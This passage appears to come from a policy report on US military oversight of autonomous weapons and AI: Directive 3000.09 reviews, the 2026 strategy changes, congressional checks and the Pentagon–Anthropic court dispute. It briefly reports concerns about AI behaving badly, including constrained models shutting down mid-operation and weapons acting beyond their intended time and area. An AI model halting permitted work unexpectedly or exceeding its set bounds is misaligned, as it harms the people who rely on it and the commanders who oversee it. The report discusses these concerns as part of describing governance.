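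| Start of formal development | Lawyers, plus three senior officials for some autonomous weapons | Whether the design is lawful and lets people use judgement |
| Before troops use it | Testers, lawyers and, for some weapons, three senior officials again | Whether it works in realistic conditions |
| Every year | Congress | Whether to pay, and on what conditions |

### Experiments on people

A team that wants to test a brain implant on volunteers needs approval from an institutional review board, a committee that weighs the risks to the volunteers and checks that they can consent freely. A Pentagon official then reviews the board's decision. By law, the Defense Department can't pay for an experiment on a person without informed consent, with narrow exceptions. Its rules also forbid officers from influencing whether their subordinates take part. The team also needs permission from the Food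 and Drug Administration if the implant is risky.

Federal rules on human research protect the volunteers in a study, not people the results might affect later. Under these rules, a review board should not count the possible long-range effects of applying the research among a study's risks. A board could therefore reject a headset study because the device might burn the scalp, but not because a commander might use it to approve strikes too quickly. A team that trains a drone swarm in a simulator has no volunteers, so it doesn't need a board's approval.

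DARPA's ethics advisers can look further ahead, as they did for the N3 headset, but DARPA decides whether to follow their advice.

### What "appropriate" human judgement means

The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, is the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons. The January 2023 version defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected.

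For example, a missile that an operator sends at a particular formation of tanks is semi-autonomous. A missile that searches a valley for any tank of a certain model is autonomous, because under the directive a tank model is a general class, not a specific group.

The directive requires both kinds of weapon to be designed to let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not define "appropriate", and it does not require a person to approve each shot or watch each attack. A commander can exercise the judgement in advance by deciding where and when to launch a weapon whose behaviour they understand.

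The directive requires the weapon to work against an enemy who adapts to it. The weapon must also finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or ask for instructions. For example, if a commander sends a drone to attack vehicles in one valley for 20 minutes, it can't carry on into the next valley. Operators also need training in the weapon's limits, and controls that show what it is doing and how to switch its functions on and off.

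Pentagon officials sometimes describe a stricter rule than this. In June 2026 one official said that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions", according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV. The official was describing current practice, which the department could change without breaking the directive. The Bloomberg report also describes a targeting doctrine that the Pentagon revised in April but did not publish. The doctrine describes future systems in which AI starts an action while a person monitors it, and suggests that the speed of war may require completely autonomous systems.

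### Which weapons need senior approval

An autonomous weapon normally needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The Under Secretary for Policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff are two of the three both times. The third is the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering before development, and the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment before fielding. An approved weapon needs a new review if its software, targets or operating environment change substantially.

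Emil Michael is one of the three officials who decide whether an autonomous weapon enters formal development. He also oversees DARPA and described his job to the Senate Armed Services Committee as delivering technology "at velocity and scale". The other two officials can still refuse approval, which matters more when one of the three has a stake in moving quickly.

The directive has many exceptions. Some systems fall outside it completely, while others must meet its general requirements but skip the senior review.

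| Example | Likely treatment |
|---|---|
| An unarmed RACER vehicle | Outside the directive |
| A program that attacks computer networks | Outside the directive |
| A mine | Outside the directive |
| A drone that attacks the truck its operator chose | Covered, but no senior review |
| A supervised battery defending a base from a missile barrage | Covered, but no senior review |
| A jammer that disables equipment without physical force | Covered, but no senior review |
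| A drone that chooses which trucks to attack | Covered, with senior review at both points |

The cyber exemption dates from the policy's first version, in 2012. Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official responsible for the policy in 2023, said that other policies governed cyber systems and that the department saw no need to add them to this one, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023). Horowitz later helped run the aircraft-identification experiments on West Point cadets.

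The exemption for defending bases and crewed vehicles applies only to weapons that a person supervises and that target equipment, not people. It makes sense because an operator has no time to choose each target during a missile barrage. But a weapon's defensive purpose is a poor guide to how often it will misidentify its target. The Patriot batteries that shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003 were also supervised defensive weapons with little time to act.

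Any of the four officials involved in these reviews can ask the Deputy Secretary of Defense to waive them in cases of urgent military need. The directive sets no time limit on a waiver. Its separate requirements for testing and legal review still apply.

Nobody outside the Defense Department knows how often the senior review has stopped anything. Human Rights Watch (2023) cites a 2019 Congressional Research Service finding that no weapon was known to have gone through the review. In January 2023 a Pentagon official declined to say whether any had. The department may have built nothing that needed a review, or may have kept the reviews secret.

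Human Rights Watch considers the directive an inadequate response to the dangers of autonomous weapons. Experts who spoke to Breaking Defense (2023) said the 2023 revision turned a vague process into a clear procedure, with a flowchart and a working group, but added no major new limits.

### An overdue update

In May 2026 Senator Joni Ernst told Michael that the Pentagon was combining AI targeting with autonomous munitions at a pace the directive "was not designed to contemplate". He agreed that it "absolutely needs updating", citing new technology, what enemies could now do and lessons from the war with Iran, where the military wanted machines that could find mines. He also expected the policy to change more often, with different rules for different levels of risk.

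On 5 June, President Trump ordered the department to update the directive. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) set a deadline of 3 September and required annual reviews after that. By early December the department did not appear to have published an update, so the January 2023 text is the latest public version. The 2024 defence authorisation act requires the department to notify the defence committees within 30 days of changing the directive, so members of Congress may learn of an update before the public does.

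In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) argues for updating the definitions instead of replacing them. Small changes could have large effects. If "specific target group" came to include every tank of one model, a missile searching a valley for those tanks would count as semi-autonomous and no longer need senior review.

### Lawyers and testers

Lawyers must review every autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon, including those that skip the senior review. They check whether each weapon complies with domestic law and the law of war, for example whether its users can direct it at military targets. If a weapon needs senior approval, they do a preliminary review before formal development and a full one before fielding. The lawyers work for the department, which rarely publishes their conclusions.

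A legal review of a weapon can't determine whether every later use will be lawful. Using a drone that attacks anything resembling a tank might be lawful in an empty desert but unlawful in a town where farmers drive tracked vehicles.

The department now wants some of these reviews to go faster. On 28 September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memorandum on counter-drone weapons (ExecutiveGov, *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*). Under the memorandum, lawyers should finish their reviews within ten days of receiving the information they need. A service may not repeat another's safety review unless a material change creates new risk, and an official who rejects a request must sign an explanation. Hegseth issued a corrected copy in November (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*).

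Faster approval could save lives at a base that has no other defence against drones. But a weapon that is safe on a remote range may be dangerous beside an airport, so officials need to treat a change of location as a material change.

The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation oversees operational testing. Congress created the office in 1983 so that somebody other than a weapon's sponsors would judge whether it works in realistic conditions. A major programme can't normally go into full production until it has completed this testing. Under Directive 3000.09, the office also sets standards for testing autonomous weapons and for collecting data after troops start using them.

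In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to shrink from 94 staff to 46 and ended its contractor support. He said that it duplicated other work and that the cuts would save more than $300 million a year. The services run most of the tests themselves, so testing won't fall by half, but fewer independent people will be left to notice when a test is too easy, while the Pentagon wants to buy far more autonomous weapons.

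Since September 2026, the Pentagon has required a person to review and approve any AI-generated change to safety-critical software, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. The White House's June memorandum orders research on making AI in national security reliable and controllable, and standard methods for testing it.

### Responsible AI after January 2026

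In 2020 the Pentagon adopted five principles for AI: it should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. "Governable" means, among other things, that people can switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. Directive 3000.09 requires weapons that use AI to follow these principles.

Hegseth took a different approach in the AI strategy he issued on 9 January 2026. Under a heading rejecting "utopian idealism", he ruled out models with ideological tuning and models whose suppliers restrict lawful military uses. He argued that moving too slowly was riskier than imperfect alignment, meaning AI that doesn't fully do what people intend. He also set up a board that can waive department rules not required by law, and called for troops to get new commercial models within 30 days of public release.

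The strategy did not expressly cancel the five principles, so the directive still requires weapons to comply with them. But a programme manager who wants to delay a system for more tests now has to argue against the Secretary's stated view of risk.

The White House memorandum replaced President Biden's 2024 memorandum on AI in national security and its associated guidance. That guidance had listed prohibited uses of AI. The new memorandum bars unlawful surveillance and keeps commanders accountable, but in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), the privacy advocacy group EPIC dismisses the memorandum's promises on constitutional rights as lip service.

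### What Congress can do

Congress can refuse to fund a programme, attach conditions to the money or write limits into law, but on autonomous weapons it has mostly asked for information. The 2025 defence authorisation act requires yearly reports on the lethal autonomous weapons that the Department of Defense approves and fields. The 2026 act requires the department to notify Congress of waivers under Directive 3000.09 and creates a steering committee to study the military effects of AI much more advanced than today's.

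Notification gives the committees a chance to object and to cut the next year's money, but it doesn't stop a weapon. Mandatory funding weakens the threat of a cut because Congress approves several years' worth at once.

The 2027 authorisation and spending bills could add conditions. *How Congress is reshaping the administration's FY27 budget* (McDougall, 2026) reports that three of the four committees responsible had marked up their versions by August. A clause in a committee's draft becomes binding only if both chambers agree on it and it becomes law.

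Hegseth's plan for an Autonomous Warfare Command by October 2027 gives Congress another chance to check this work. The president can create the command and notify Congress within 60 days, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Pentagon Seeks To Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* (2026). But the Senate would have to approve its four-star commander, and the budget and buying powers Hegseth wants for it may need new legislation.

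Senator Elissa Slotkin told the May hearing that Congress should provide "left and right limits" for AI, as it did for nuclear technology. She also said a private company shouldn't decide the rules. The Pentagon and Anthropic were already in court over that question.

### The dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, signed an agreement with the Pentagon in July 2025 that restricted some military uses. Michael told the senators that the terms prohibited battlefield management, weapons development, directing interceptions and targeting an enemy's military infrastructure. The contract isn't public, so outsiders can't check his description. He promised to try to show the contract to Senator Gary Peters.

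Relations between Anthropic and the military worsened in early 2026. According to The Cipher Brief, Michael said Anthropic had questioned whether the military had used the company's software inappropriately in the raid that seized Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Hegseth's January strategy then called for AI contracts to allow "any lawful use".

Anthropic refused to drop its limits on fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained why in a public statement on 26 February. He wrote that today's models weren't reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, and that Anthropic had offered to work with the department on research to improve them. He also argued that the law on surveillance had not caught up with what AI could do, so a promise to obey the law would not have met his concern.

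Michael, arguing the Pentagon's position, said troops couldn't depend on a system if a company could shut it off because it disliked how the military was using it. He added that seven other companies had accepted the department's terms.

Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude, and in March the Pentagon formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. The label is meant to protect national security systems from sabotage by foreign adversaries (Associated Press, *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans*, 2026). Hegseth used two laws to apply it, so Anthropic sued in two courts.

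After the May hearing, The Cipher Brief relayed news reports that the White House chief of staff had overruled the designation for Anthropic's contract with the National Security Agency. The revised contract reportedly dropped the "any lawful use" language and restricted the processing of data on American citizens. If this second-hand account is right, the government accepted a limit from Anthropic much like one it had previously refused.

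In August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one of the two designations. She found that the administration had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety. She also blocked the government-wide ban and Hegseth's order barring military contractors from doing business with the company.

On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two to one, according to The Straits Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of AI startup Anthropic*. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that "overly constrained AI models" might shut down unexpectedly and cause military operations to fail. The majority also rejected the retaliation claim. In her dissent, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson wrote that the law did not treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply chain risk, according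 to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

Each ruling concerned a different law, so both could stand. The surviving designation restricts the use of Claude by the military, and by contractors in Pentagon work, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic said it was considering seeking further review, including by the full appeals court.

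### A contract as a safety rule

An AI company's contract can be stricter than government policy. Directive 3000.09 allows fully autonomous weapons that pass its reviews, but Anthropic's terms prohibited them. Anthropic also knew more than most buyers about how its model fails.

A contract is a weak substitute for a public rule. It binds only one supplier, and the Pentagon could turn to seven others. The two sides can keep it secret, as they did here, even from senators who oversee the department. A company can also change its mind when it needs the money, and voters have no say in what it decides.

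The June memorandum weakens this check further. It requires agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can disable or materially change an AI system that troops depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. It also directs agencies to end contracts with firms that repeatedly act against the policy, though it allows waivers of up to a year. The concern about reliability is legitimate, since a missile defence system must not stop working during an attack. A company can still refuse to sign a contract, but once it signs, it will have less influence over how the military uses its model.

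### Research that is not yet a weapon

Senior review under Directive 3000.09 begins at formal development. For a major programme, this is Milestone B, the decision to start engineering a system for production. Milestone B falls roughly between categories 6.4 and 6.5 in the research budget, so a project can pass through basic research, applied research, advanced technology and prototypes before the three officials have to review it.

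The directive's general requirements apply to weapon design from the start, and a prototype that troops take on a real operation counts as fielded. But tests and experiments do not count as fielding, and the directive does not apply to an AI program with no weapon attached. A team can therefore train software to hunt aircraft in a simulator without any of the reviews required for a missile.

There are good reasons not to review early research. Nobody may know yet what it will be used for, since the same navigation software could guide an ambulance or a bomb. Most projects will also fail. In the earlier example of staged testing, only ten projects in 100 reached the full prototype, so reviewing them all at the start would take ten times as many reviews as waiting until that stage. Review delays could also drive away university researchers and hold up safety work that has to build dangerous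 things to study them, as when a red team must write an attack to test a defence.

However, a late review may not be able to change much. Researchers may already have published the method, and a rival can copy it whether or not the Pentagon builds the weapon. By Milestone B, contractors have hired staff and officials have promised delivery dates. Some safeguards, such as a record of why the software chose a target, are also much cheaper to include early. And when the Pentagon aims to give troops new commercial models within 30 days, there may be too little development time for a later review to catch a problem.

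The case for leaving research alone is strongest for basic science and seedlings (small exploratory projects), where little money is at stake and the uses are unclear. It is much weaker once a project is about to enter its expensive phase. DARPA already reviews projects at that point, so it could require each manager to explain what success would make possible, who might copy it and what finding would justify stopping. Most answers would take an afternoon to check. For the few that raise serious concerns, DARPA could bring in reviewers from outside the programme and let them delay the next payment.
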